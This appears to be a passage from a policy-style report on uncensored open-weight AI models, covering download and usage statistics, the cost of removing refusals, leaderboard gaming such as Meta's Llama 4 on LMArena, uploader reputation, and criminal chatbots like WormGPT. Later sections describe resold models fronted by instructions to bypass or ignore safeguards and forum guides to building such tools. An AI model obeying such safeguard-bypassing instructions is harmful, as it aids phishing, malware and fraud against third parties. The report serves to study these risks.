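The uncensored 35B-A3B had almost as many likes on Hugging Face as the standard official release, with 2,150 in June compared with about 2,400 in July. The gap was wider for the 27B model, where an uncensored version had 462 likes and the standard release had 1,980. But likes measure enthusiasm among hobbyists rather than the number of users, because they come from people who have a Hugging Face account and care enough to click. Someone who uses Qwen through an employer's software may never have heard of the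 site.

### A cleaner count of downloads

Hugging Face's internal records allow a better count than its public download figures. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used these records in *Economies of Open Intelligence* to study 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

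Old models still looked far too popular after this cleaning. Automated tests of vLLM, a program for running models on servers, download a small, outdated language model every time they run, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. For some comparisons, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted only the downloads from each model's first year.

None of the ten most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025 was an uncensored language model. The tenth had 0.8% of downloads, so no single uncensored language model can have had more, though all of them together could still have had a substantial share. The re-uploaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second with 2.4%, just behind DeepSeek-R1, and an archive copy had another 1.1%. An unofficial upload can therefore be among the most downloaded models, at least when the official page is gone.

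The researchers also had people check how developers had made the 2,875 most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. Supervised fine-tunes made up 21% of the downloads, models with continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of general data) made up 16%, and quantised models made up 4%.

A chatbot that a company fine-tunes from its own raw model counts as a derivative in these shares, even though it is the official release most people want. The shares therefore don't measure the popularity of unofficial models. They also don't separate uncensored fine-tunes from any others.

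The 4% figure also understates the current use of quantised models, which made up 12.2% of downloads in 2025. Three groups that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Many people therefore get official models from an intermediary, so a comparison that counts only downloads from the developer's own page will underestimate official use.

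Download tables can also hide uncensored models. Researchers can credit a derivative's downloads to either its maker or the developer of the original model, and Longpre and colleagues do both in different analyses. In a chart where every Qwen derivative is credited to Alibaba, downloads of the uncensored ones are part of Alibaba's total. The data also cover only models that were still public at the time of collection, so they omit any uncensored model that Hugging Face or its uploader had already deleted.

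### Tokens on OpenRouter

The number of tokens a model processes is a better measure of its use than downloads, which show only who obtained it. OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to hundreds of hosted models, has the largest public record of tokens. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed over 100 trillion of them in *State of AI* and found that the share processed by open-weight models grew to about a third by late 2025.

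No maker of uncensored derivatives was among the ten open-weight developers whose models processed the most tokens between November 2024 and November 2025. DeepSeek came first with 14.37 trillion tokens, followed by Qwen with 5.59 trillion and Meta's Llama with 3.96 trillion. Google came tenth with 0.82 trillion, so the most popular maker of uncensored derivatives had less than 6% of DeepSeek's total.

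Roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens processed by open-weight models, and programming 15% to 20%. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open models for roleplay partly because these models often have looser content filters. Most of this roleplay seems to involve official releases, so it may not show strong demand for uncensored models. Roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of the use of DeepSeek's own models.

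Models are also unlikely to refuse most roleplay. Across open and closed models, nearly 60% of roleplay tokens were about role-playing games and 15.4% were adult content. If the proportions were the same for open-weight models, adult content would make up about 8% of all their tokens. Closed models still handled 42% of roleplay in late 2025, down from about 70% in May, so strict filters had not driven away all roleplay users.

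The token figures also overstate how many people roleplay. A language model has to process the whole conversation again before each reply, and OpenRouter counts those tokens each time. Suppose someone exchanges 50 messages of 200 tokens each with a fictional character, half of them written by the model. The conversation contains 10,000 tokens of text, but OpenRouter would count 130,000. It would count only 400 for someone who asks one question and gets one answer of the same length, so the roleplayer would count as much as 325 of these people.

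OpenRouter's customers aren't typical AI users either. They are mostly developers and enthusiasts who pay by the token and choose a model by name, while most people use whichever model their app runs on. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure of open-model use because its selection and customer base are limited and its figures are skewed towards models that are hard to rent elsewhere. The labels for roleplay and other topics come from a sample of about 0.25% of prompts, taken from customers who agreed to share data in return for a discount, and people with something to hide were probably less likely to agree.

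The biggest gap in OpenRouter's data is home use. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that people often run small models on their own machines, where OpenRouter can't track them. Uncensored models are likely to be more common there than on a service that keeps billing records. OpenRouter's figures are therefore good evidence that official releases dominate hosted use, but weak evidence about home use.

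### How long users wait for an uncensored version

An uncensored version can come out as little as a day after the official release. Featherless' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B* (2026), a page from a company that rents out open models, dates Unsloth's ordinary copy to 16 April. The uncensored version that later reached 3.96 million downloads was finished by 17 April, when it was last updated. A delay of months would lose an uncensored version many users, since a better model might have appeared by then, but for the most popular models, delay explains little of why people stay with the official release.

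### What removing refusals costs

Changing a model's weights to stop it refusing requests can also damage its other abilities. A published test compared the official Qwen3.5-27B with an uncensored version that had about 216,000 downloads and whose maker described the method used to uncensor it as crude. The test used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and TruthfulQA, the misconceptions test that Delangue had cited in GPT-4chan's favour.

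| Test | Official | Uncensored | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 84.44% | 83.78% | −0.66 |
| MMLU, humanities | 78.47% | 77.05% | −1.42 |
| TruthfulQA, one correct answer | 40.27% | 34.52% | −5.75 |
| TruthfulQA, several correct answers | 58.25% | 51.39% | −6.87 |

The small drop on MMLU could partly be chance, and one group of subjects improved by half a point. The loss on TruthfulQA is harder to attribute to chance. It fits the idea that training a model to refuse also makes it more likely to contradict popular beliefs, though the edit may just have made the model more agreeable. Neither test covers coding or long tasks, where many users would notice damage first.

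How much uncensoring damages a model varies greatly with how carefully the maker does it. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, a comparison on Hugging Face, tested 23 modified versions of Google's Gemma 4 E4B. Fifteen of them beat the official release on a test of school mathematics, apparently because they reasoned more briefly. The most damaged version was also the most downloaded, with 796,331 downloads in total.

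This suggests that users don't reliably pick the best uncensored version. But the comparison left out at least one major rival. In the 30 days to 30 May, the damaged model had 333,000 downloads, while an uncensored E4B from another account had 691,000. The rival's count had dropped to 437,000 by 16 June, according to Hugging Face, so its lead may not have lasted.

### How often the official release refuses

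An uncensored version has an advantage only when the official one would refuse. Featherless reports that the official Qwen3.6-35B-A3B refused 40% of the requests in one test and that the uncensored version refused none. The requests were presumably chosen to provoke refusals, and the official release still didn't refuse most of them. In the Gemma comparison, the official E4B complied with 30.8% of harmful requests and the badly damaged version with 72%. Such requests are much less common in ordinary use, so many users may never see a refusal.

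Suppose the official model refuses a fraction q of a user's requests, and the uncensored model has lost a fraction L of its ability. If a refusal is worth nothing to the user, and the uncensored model handles the refused requests as well as any others, it is the better choice whenever q is greater than L.

On MMLU, the uncensored Qwen3.5-27B lost 0.66 points out of 84.44, or 0.8%. By that measure, it would be the better choice for anyone who is refused more than about once in 128 requests. On the first TruthfulQA test it lost 14%, which raises the threshold to about once in seven requests. A programmer who is never refused would be better off with the official release, even if the loss is tiny. Someone writing violent fiction or testing a company's defences might accept a much larger loss.

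### General use and refused requests

For general use, official releases and ordinary copies of them are far more popular than uncensored versions. In the best-matched download figures, one leading uncensored version had about 5% as many downloads as the official release. The most successful one reached 17% to 28%, but the dates for that comparison match less well. On OpenRouter, no maker of uncensored derivatives came close to the main developers. The number of people using each kind is unknown, but hosted services and company software probably widen the official lead. Uncensored versions may have a large share among hobbyists who run models at home, and an uncensored version of 35B-A3B has overtaken a popular ordinary copy.

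Uncensored versions could answer more of the requests that official releases are supposed to refuse, even if they are used less overall. Suppose the official version of a model receives 1,000 requests for every 100 that its uncensored versions receive. If 1% of the requests to the official version are harmful and it answers 60% of those, it gives six harmful answers. If 10% of the requests to the uncensored versions are harmful and they answer all of those, they give ten. The uncensored versions would then produce 63% of the harmful answers while handling 9% of all requests.

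The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. If 3% of requests to the official version were harmful, it would give 18 harmful answers and the uncensored versions would still give 10. The balance probably also differs by subject. Uncensored versions add little for sexual fiction if the official release readily writes it. They matter most for requests that official releases nearly always refuse, although some people will get round those refusals by rewording the request or switching to another official model.

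Public pressure on developers such as Alibaba and Google can therefore influence most use of open-weight models, because most people use what these companies release, either directly or as a faithful copy. If a company makes its next model less flattering or more careful with vulnerable users, most of those who adopt it will get the change. Stricter refusals are less likely to affect the people they are meant to stop, because those people have the strongest reason to switch to an uncensored version, which may be available the next day.

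## What leaderboards and community reputation reward in open models

Open models face reputational pressure, much of it from the people who run them. These users consult rankings, follow uploaders they trust and warn each other about bad files. In April 2025 they quickly noticed that Meta had submitted one version of a model to a popular ranking and released another.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Counting wins alone would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents, so LMArena uses the Bradley–Terry method, which statisticians also apply to sports. It gives each model a score, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

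P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A 100-point lead raises the higher-scoring model's chance to 64%. LMArena chooses the scores that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models link them.

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in early April 2025. An "experimental" version ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and many users assumed it was the one they could download, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. They soon noticed that the released model did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had won votes.

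LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the votes, with the prompts and answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also changed its rules and added the released version to the ranking, where it came 32nd.

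Meta had not broken an explicit rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not forbid customised versions and that the name Meta used included the word "experimental". But Meta had not explained that the result did not apply to the downloadable model. The downloadable model was still reasonably capable, ranking 15th of 101 models on an index of ability tests at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

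The fullest account of how this hurt Meta comes from Yann LeCun, one of its most prominent researchers, in an interview he gave on leaving the company. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and reports that the team used different models for different tests. Mark Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun was leaving to found a startup and had little reason to be kind. Llama 4 had also disappointed people in other ways, so the rigged scores may not have been the only cause.

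*Life After Llama* reports that Meta released its next model, Muse Spark, a year later as a closed model. Nothing shows that the scandal caused this change. If the scandal contributed, then pressure on a developer of open models helped lead it to stop releasing weights, which did not improve the weights already in circulation.

Open weights made this deception easier to expose, because anyone could download Maverick and compare it with the version on LMArena. The problem was also unusually easy to fix, because LMArena could correct the misleading score on its own website without anyone having to change the copies on users' computers.

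### Choosing among many versions

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions Meta tested on LMArena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions there in March 2025. The paper combined records of two million votes on 243 models. Companies could withhold the scores of unreleased versions. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on LMArena.

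A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score gains an advantage even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so some are too high by luck, and the highest of many probably is. Researchers demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice without telling LMArena. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

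LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says this difference was within the margin of error of about 20 points either way. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can withhold scores can publish the one where the error is in its favour.

The main dispute is over how much a company gains by testing several versions of a model. Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation, but their paper gives about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in. Against an equally good model, 11 extra points would raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to 51.6%, and 50 would raise it to 57%.

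Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between second place and 32nd. The experimental Maverick was different, and an advantage in style doesn't disappear as more people vote. LMArena argues that any large gain must come from real improvement and that it is good to help companies find their best model, but "best" here means the one voters prefer. Surge AI examined 500 of the votes, disagreed with 52%, and concluded that voters reward an impressive style over accuracy. It sells training data, so it has an interest in casting doubt on free public votes. Still, OpenAI had made a similar mistake with the flattering GPT-4o by giving too much weight to users' immediate approval.

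Developers can also train on the prompts that LMArena's visitors enter. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of this data in fine-tuning from 0% to 70%, a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions judged by an AI model, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

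The researchers wanted LMArena to publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena promised a milder change, which was to mark a released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Willison complained that LMArena's first replies did not address the point about picking the best score. The scandal made it harder for companies to submit one model and release another, but they can still tune the released model to win votes.

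### A ranking for people who dislike refusals

People who run uncensored models often consult a different ranking, the Uncensored General Intelligence (UGI) Leaderboard, by the pseudonymous DontPlanToEnd. Its Hugging Face page has about 2,200 likes, nearly as many as the official release of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had in July 2026.

An older version of the test had about 65 questions on five subjects that models often refuse to discuss. The main score was the average over the five subjects, and a model had to be willing to answer and factually right to do well. A separate willingness score, out of ten, measured how far a user could push a model before it refused or added an ethical disclaimer. Hampetiudo asked for a combined average in *Add a tab for the average score between UGI, W/10 and I/10*, and the reply was that the willingness and intelligence scores came from subsets of the same questions.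 DontPlanToEnd keeps the questions secret so nobody can train a model on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them.

Users scrutinise the scores anyway. In a discussion called *Next Leaderboard Update Plans*, one user pointed out that the willingness score rested on only 11 questions, so the difference between 9.1 and 10 could be chance. Under a standard formula the user recommended, a model that answers all 11 might still refuse about a quarter of similar questions. DontPlanToEnd replied that a model usually gives the same answers when asked again. Consistent answers remove one source of chance, but a different set of 11 questions could still have ranked the models differently. DontPlanToEnd agreed that more questions would help, and planned to stop instructing models to be uncensored when calculating the main score, so that the score would measure the model and not the effect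 of the instruction.

Another user's ranking gives willingness even more weight. The formula that darkc0de, in *UGI Index*, applies to DontPlanToEnd's data is:

Index = (3 × UGI + 2 × intelligence + writing) × willingness

A hypothetical model that scores 60 on each of the first three measures and 5 on willingness has an index of 360 × 5 = 1,800. A weaker model that scores 45 on each but 9 on willingness gets 270 × 9 = 2,430 and ranks higher. The formula also counts willingness twice, because refusals already lower the UGI score. According to the page, top models should be "OBEDIENT to the user".

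There are legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested how models respond to requests for political flyers and poems. The models refused 34% of requests for material critical of restrictive governments and 14% of requests for material critical of permissive ones. A model that refuses less could be more useful to dissidents as well as to criminals.

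Well-known companies face this pressure too. SpeechMap, a project that tests whether models will write contentious speech, ranks developers by name. xAI lost first place to the French company Mistral after releasing Grok 4.20. The model scored 98.2% when it reasoned before answering, but without reasoning it refused much more often and scored only 62.6%.

No one seems to have published a comparison of UGI ranks and downloads, so it is unclear whether a high rank brings a model more users. The most downloaded version in the Gemma comparison was also the most damaged, so the link between quality and downloads may be weak. But some people do care about being ranked. Hugging Face's list of recent activity for DontPlanToEnd includes a request to test the third version of an uncensored Gemma 4.

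### How uploaders gain standing

Most uploaders of uncensored models get little recognition. Those that Lin and colleagues found averaged 15,461 downloads but only seven likes. A few names become well known. Hugging Face displays an account's followers and its models' likes, and gives each model a trending score that helps determine how prominently it appears. DontPlanToEnd has 636 followers without having published a model, so a pseudonymous user can gain standing just by judging other people's work.

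Forum recommendations send users to particular accounts. When someone with an ordinary gaming computer asked on Hugging Face's forum for uncensored models, a reply in *Top 5 models i can run with my hardware* recommended four uploaders and said what each specialised in. It suggested using UGI to find models that rarely refuse, and looking at likes, downloads and Reddit posts to find candidates. It also warned that none of these proves a model is good, and advised the user to test three to five models on their own prompts.

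Reviews show what users look for in a model. One person's annotated collection, *Favorite Models*, praises an uncensored Gemma for following complex instructions and criticises a newer Gemma for purple prose and repetition. It recommends another model to people whose computers have plenty of memory. Such reviews can matter more to an uploader than a download count, because they explain why somebody kept the model.

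Model makers also credit each other. The page for *GRM 2.6 Opus Heretic MTP*, an uncensored derivative of Qwen3.6-27B, thanks the makers of its parent models and cites a repair method that a named user posted on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home. The same page states that users are solely responsible for what they do with the model and that its outputs "carry your fingerprints, not the model's".

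An uploader with a reputation has a reason to fix technical faults. In August 2026 the uploader of *Qwen3.8 27B Unleashed GGUF* (2026) found that two of nine compressed versions were broken, withdrew them, rebuilt and tested them, and posted the exact time before which downloads were affected. This is close to a product recall, which open weights supposedly make impossible. But each user had to download the file again, and people will do that to replace a broken file but not to remove a behaviour they enjoy.

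### What changes from parent to derivative

The family trees on Hugging Face show which traits makers change when they build on somebody else's model. Licences tend to become less restrictive. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes. For 94% of licence pairs, changes followed that order more often than they reversed it. Fitting the order to the data guarantees some agreement, but 94% is far more than random changes would produce. Seven of the first eight licences were commercial or otherwise restrictive, while none of the last eight was commercial.

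On average, a derivative's model card is about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's. Phrases that mark a card as automatically generated appear only in the cards of fine-tunes and add-ons such as LoRAs, so the software for making these probably writes the cards by default. Derivatives also list fewer languages than their parents, and the languages listed shift strongly towards English.

These findings show what makers do, but not necessarily what users reward. In the Price equation, they belong to the last term, the change between a model and its successors. To show selection by users, researchers would have to find that models with permissive licences or short cards get more downloads or derivatives than similar models without them. Makers may write short cards just to save time. Still, users evidently don't punish missing documentation enough to prevent it, and the card is where a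 maker would normally describe a model's risks.

### Harm to people who don't use the model

Across these rankings and reviews, users reward models for ability, willingness to answer and a pleasing style, and punish them for broken files and misleading scores. None of the measures includes harm to third parties, such as the person in a fake nude or the victim of a fraud.

The reason is probably that the victims are not customers. In Boudry and Friederich's airline example, passengers care about safety because they are on the plane. A woman whose classmate makes a fake picture of her never downloaded the model, has no vote in a ranking and may not know which model he used. From the classmate's point of view, the model did what he asked. A reputation system run by users can therefore work well and still favour models that harm other people.

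Hugging Face has a label for sensitive models, "Not-For-All-Audiences", but Lin and colleagues found it on only 16.5% of the uncensored models they identified. The label describes the content a model may produce, not whether that content has harmed anyone, and it may even help people find the model.

### Would safety rankings help?

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* observes that hundreds of public tests rank what models can do, while developers mostly measure safety privately and against their own standards. Some organisations have tried to change this. *Hugging Face introduces leaderboards to evaluate model performance and trustworthiness* describes earlier rankings that measured problems such as toxic answers and leaks of confidential information. Propensity Labs' *LLM Propensity Evaluation Leaderboard* is meant partly for organisations choosing a model and includes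 a measure of how often models invent facts.

A newer ranking puts more pressure on developers by comparing how secure their models are. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models and estimated what it would cost an attacker to get each one to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks the models from least to most secure. A company that hopes to sell to banks or governments would want to avoid being ranked least secure.

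Such a ranking can influence the developers of official releases because they have customers who care about safety. It is unlikely to influence the makers of uncensored models, whose users could treat the least secure model as the winner. These users already have a similar list in the UGI Leaderboard.

A more useful test for open-weight models would measure how well their safeguards survive attempts to remove them. The Combating Terrorism Center article recommends testing this before release. The results would put pressure on Alibaba, Google and other developers with reputations to protect, while they can still change every copy. Microsoft's Phi models may already be harder to modify than most, so developers could perhaps compete on resistance to modification.

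Testers would have to score unnecessary refusals separately. If they treated every refusal as a sign of safety, developers could climb the ranking by refusing harmless questions and requests for political criticism, which would give more users a reason to switch to an uncensored version. Testers should also evaluate the files that the developer publishes, which is easy with open weights and would prevent a repeat of Meta's substitution.

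## Reputation among anonymous sellers, from drug markets to criminal chatbots

Many people who upload and rank open-weight models use pseudonyms, and some clearly care what others think of those names. A pseudonym can carry a reputation as long as its owner keeps using it and other people can see its record. The best evidence on how well this works comes from online sellers of illegal drugs, who have much stronger reasons to hide than model makers, and whose customers can't take them to court.

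### What a good name is worth

A seller who takes payment in advance can deliver the goods or keep the money and send nothing. Delivering is the better choice if the future profit from a good reputation is greater than the one-time gain from cheating.

Suppose an established drug seller earns $800 a week, a newcomer earns $300, and a known cheat earns nothing. Each week, the business has a 10% chance of ending because the police arrest the seller or the market closes. The seller can expect nine more weeks of trade, so the seller's good name is worth 9 × $800 = $7,200. A seller who could gain $5,000 by not sending this week's orders would do better to send them.

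The answer changes if the seller can drop the name and open a new account for free. An established seller earns $500 a week more than a newcomer, so a seller who cheats loses only that amount each week until the new account has a good rating. If that takes 12 weeks, the expected loss is about $3,200, allowing for the chance that the business ends first, and the seller does better by cheating and keeping the $5,000. If buyers trusted newcomers as much as established sellers, cheating would cost the seller nothing.

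Buyers have to treat newcomers worse than established sellers, because any newcomer could be a cheat returning under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick 1999; journal version 2001) calculates how much this lowers average payoffs. In its model, players meet in random pairs. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the partner loses 1. Everybody can see the full record of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free. Cooperation survives if all newcomers, including honest ones, "pay their dues" by letting established players cheat them at first. If a tenth of the players leave and are replaced each round, the dues lower the average payoff by about 5%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large group whose members sometimes make mistakes.

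They also considered two remedies, an entry fee and a pseudonym that each person can get only once. A fee makes new names expensive, but one high enough to deter rich cheats keeps out poor newcomers. With once-only pseudonyms, an intermediary checks who is asking and issues one name per person, using encryption so that even the intermediary can't tell which name belongs to whom. A hub could use such a system to stop banned uploaders from coming back under new names, and it wouldn't have to publish anyone's identity. But many uploaders would probably refuse to prove who they are, even to an intermediary.

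### Evidence from online drug markets

Silk Road was the first online market for illegal drugs that hid its users' identities and locations. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase. Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017), in *Order without Law*, analysed its transactions and found that sellers with better rating histories charged higher prices and sold their goods faster than those with bad ratings or none. Ruiter (2019), in *Reputation influences collaboration within cryptomarket for drugs*, points out that earlier evidence had come mostly from small experiments and from legal markets. In legal markets, the courts might also have deterred sellers from cheating.

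Highly rated sellers may also differ in other ways, such as having better drugs. A fraud in 2015 made it possible to separate the effect of ratings from these differences. In mid-March the administrators of Evolution, one of the two dominant markets, took the site offline and stole an estimated $34 million of their users' bitcoin. Evolution had a reputation for stability and professionalism, but its administrators could presumably make more by stealing the money it held than by preserving that reputation. Many of its sellers moved to Agora, the other large market, where they had to start again without ratings.

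Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, followed these sellers from one site to the other. The sellers' prices fell gradually, by up to 9% on average, and recovered after 12 to 13 weeks, about as long as a new seller needed to build a high rating. Eschenbaum and Liebert calculated that being recognised as a good seller was worth an extra $1,650 a week in revenue.

Other studies have found weaker effects. *The Risk Creates the Reward* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which about 41% of studies found that a good reputation had no effect on price or lowered it. One possible reason is that buyers often can't tell sellers apart by their ratings. Of 184,804 pieces of feedback left on Silk Road over eight months, 97.8% gave four or five stars, according to Nautilus.

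Another reason is that some goods are easier to check than others. Holtkamp and colleagues studied 10,465 exchanges on a later market, Silk Road 3.1. They found that ratings affected prices more for non-prescription drugs than for prescription drugs, whose packaging and markings buyers can see in photographs. They found little sign that ratings mattered more for drugs with heavier criminal penalties. Buyers seem to rely on reputation mainly when they can't inspect the goods.

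### Taking a name to another market

Drug markets rarely last much longer than a year, so a reputation that ended with each site would be worth little. Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter (2020), in *Reputation transferability across contexts*, traced more than 7,500 seller accounts and 2.5 million feedback messages across three markets. The sellers who moved under the same identity were mostly successful ones, and their history gave them an advantage over newcomers. A reputation evidently survives a move but loses some of its value, since the Evolution sellers had to cut their prices for three months.

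Sellers prove who they are with a pair of encryption keys, one published and one kept secret. Only the holder of the secret key can sign a message that the public key will verify, so a seller who moves to a new site can show that they ran the old account. An impostor who copies the seller's name can't produce that signature without the secret key.

Norbutas and colleagues suggest that portable reputations help the drug trade recover quickly after police close a market. Similarly, an uploader of models who lost an account on Hugging Face could open one on another hub and keep their most important followers, if those followers could check that it was the same person.

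### Criminal chatbots in 2023

Sellers of criminal chatbots appeared on underground forums within months of ChatGPT's release. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine such forums and marketplaces, posted between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 25 that advertised a total of 14 services. The sellers promised help with writing malware, phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and scam websites. The researchers also found 198 free chatbots with similar abilities on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary platforms where people publish their own chatbots.

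The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free trial copies and seven by paying. To find out which model each one ran on, they read its code, watched its network traffic or compared its writing with that of known models.

| Service | Advertised price | Model behind it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | Stopped working in January 2024 |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | Stopped working in January 2024 |
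| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Website closed by March 2024 |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Still working in March 2024 |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Apparently an uncensored Llama 2 | Still working in March 2024 |
| WormGPT | €109 a month | GPT-J, according to its seller | Researchers paid but got no access |
| FraudGPT | €90 a month | Unknown | Researchers paid but got no access |
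| BLACKHATGPT | $199 a month | Unknown | Researchers paid but got no access |

Several of these "criminal" models were OpenAI's own, resold either with instructions meant to bypass their safeguards or in older versions that had few. When OpenAI retired the Davinci models on 4 January 2024, it disabled Evil-GPT, WolfGPT and a third service, DarkGPT, at once. The retirement was routine and not a response to scandal, but it shows that the owner of a hosted model can cut off even criminals who resell it, which it could not do to a seller using downloaded weights.

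Reputation protected these buyers much less than it protected drug buyers. Other customers complained that the sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and two more services had cheated them, but they did so in separate discussion threads, and the listings themselves carried no scam reports. Only ten of the 25 listings had any feedback. By March 2024, 24 of the listings were still up, though only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked.

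The theory suggests this is because most of the sellers had little standing to lose. They had opened their accounts after February 2023 and seemed to use them only to promote these services. Some offered free trial copies, which can be seen as the dues a newcomer pays to earn buyers' trust. But an old account did not guarantee delivery. WormGPT's seller had the oldest one, dating from January 2021, and buyers still reported paying and receiving nothing.

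The researchers also reported the free chatbots to Poe and FlowGPT. Poe, owned by the question-and-answer company Quora, asked for their names, while FlowGPT did not reply. In March 2024, 87 of the 125 on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available. Quora has a brand to protect, but the private report led to the removal of at most 30% of those on Poe. Press coverage might have achieved more.

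### How WormGPT closed and its name lived on

WormGPT went on sale on Hack Forums in June 2023. Its seller, who used the name "Last", said it ran on a version of GPT-J that had been further trained on malware. Kilcher had made GPT-4chan from the same open-weight model. Krebs on Security (2023), a site run by an investigative journalist, traced Last to a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal. A Hack Forums feature revealed the account's earlier names, one of which also appeared on a TikTok profile. The account history that may reassure buyers can also help investigators identify the seller.

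The programmer said in an interview that WormGPT was becoming "a more controlled environment". It now blocked requests about murder, kidnapping, ransomware and financial crime, among other subjects. Krebs on Security links the change to customers' attempts to use the service for ransomware and phishing. Bad publicity may also have played a part, since WormGPT's Telegram channel had carried complaints about its press coverage and insistent claims that it was uncensored but not criminal. If so, exposure can lead even a pseudonymous seller to make some repairs, as long as the product is a hosted service. But the repair was half-hearted, and in late July Last was still promising forum users malware that almost no antivirus program would detect.

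The interview appeared on 8 August. The seller closed WormGPT the same day, after more than a hundred news outlets had covered it, according to SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026). The closure may not have been complete. In their 2024 study, Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments, worth $28,325, to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses, the last on 12 September. WormGPT's shop pages were still online in June 2024.

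On 9 August another seller was already advertising Evil-GPT as the best alternative to WormGPT. Others then took over the WormGPT name. SOCRadar, a security company, describes two versions that researchers at Cato Networks examined. One, from October 2024, ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model. The other, from February 2025, passed requests to xAI's Grok with instructions to ignore its safeguards. Neither seller had trained a new model. Xataka On's *Cybercriminals Are Selling Unfiltered AI Models* calls WormGPT a label for versions with no direct connection to one another.

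A legitimate company would have sued these imitators. WormGPT's original seller could have exposed them by signing a message with an old key, but had quit and had no reason to defend the name. Press coverage had made the name famous, and anybody could profit from it. The scandal seems to have both shut down the original product and advertised its successors.

Buyers now get mixed results. HEAL Security reports that WormGPT 4 has been on sale since about 27 September 2025 and that its Telegram channel has attracted over 500 subscribers. Access costs $50 a month, according to *Hacking as a Prompt*, while a rival, KawaiiGPT, is free. SOCRadar bought access from another site using the WormGPT name and received it through a Telegram bot within an hour. The bot wrote a working imitation of Google's sign-in page, a keylogger that anyone could have found online, and ransomware that barely worked.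 SOCRadar called the experience mediocre, though it sells protection against such threats and had no obvious reason to play them down.

Customers of criminal chatbots also risk having their data exposed. In February 2026, someone posted what they said was the customer database of one WormGPT site, with the emails and payment data of over 19,000 users.

### Free alternatives

WormGPT's seller admitted to Krebs that the service differed from other uncensored AI only in its large dataset. By 2025 buyers had thousands of free alternatives. Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models, most of which they identified through links to other models and datasets. Many makers don't disclose whether a model refuses requests, but they often name its parent or the data used to train it. The researchers linked 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets into a network, labelled some of the models by hand, and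 trained a program to infer the rest from a model's description and its relatives. In tests on models they had already labelled, the program was right almost 99% of the time. The method covered only models whose makers disclosed something, so the true total was probably higher.

They also searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 about uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a substitute for WormGPT or FraudGPT at home, and one shared the code for a free "DarkGPT". These users weren't selling anything, so they had no customers to cheat, and a buyer who followed their advice no longer needed to trust a seller.

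Businesses use the same free models, sometimes without saying so. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users, offered two Dolphin models under the names "LLMv1" and "LLMv2". The maker of a renamed model gets no credit for it, and if the service causes a scandal, the public may never learn which model it used.

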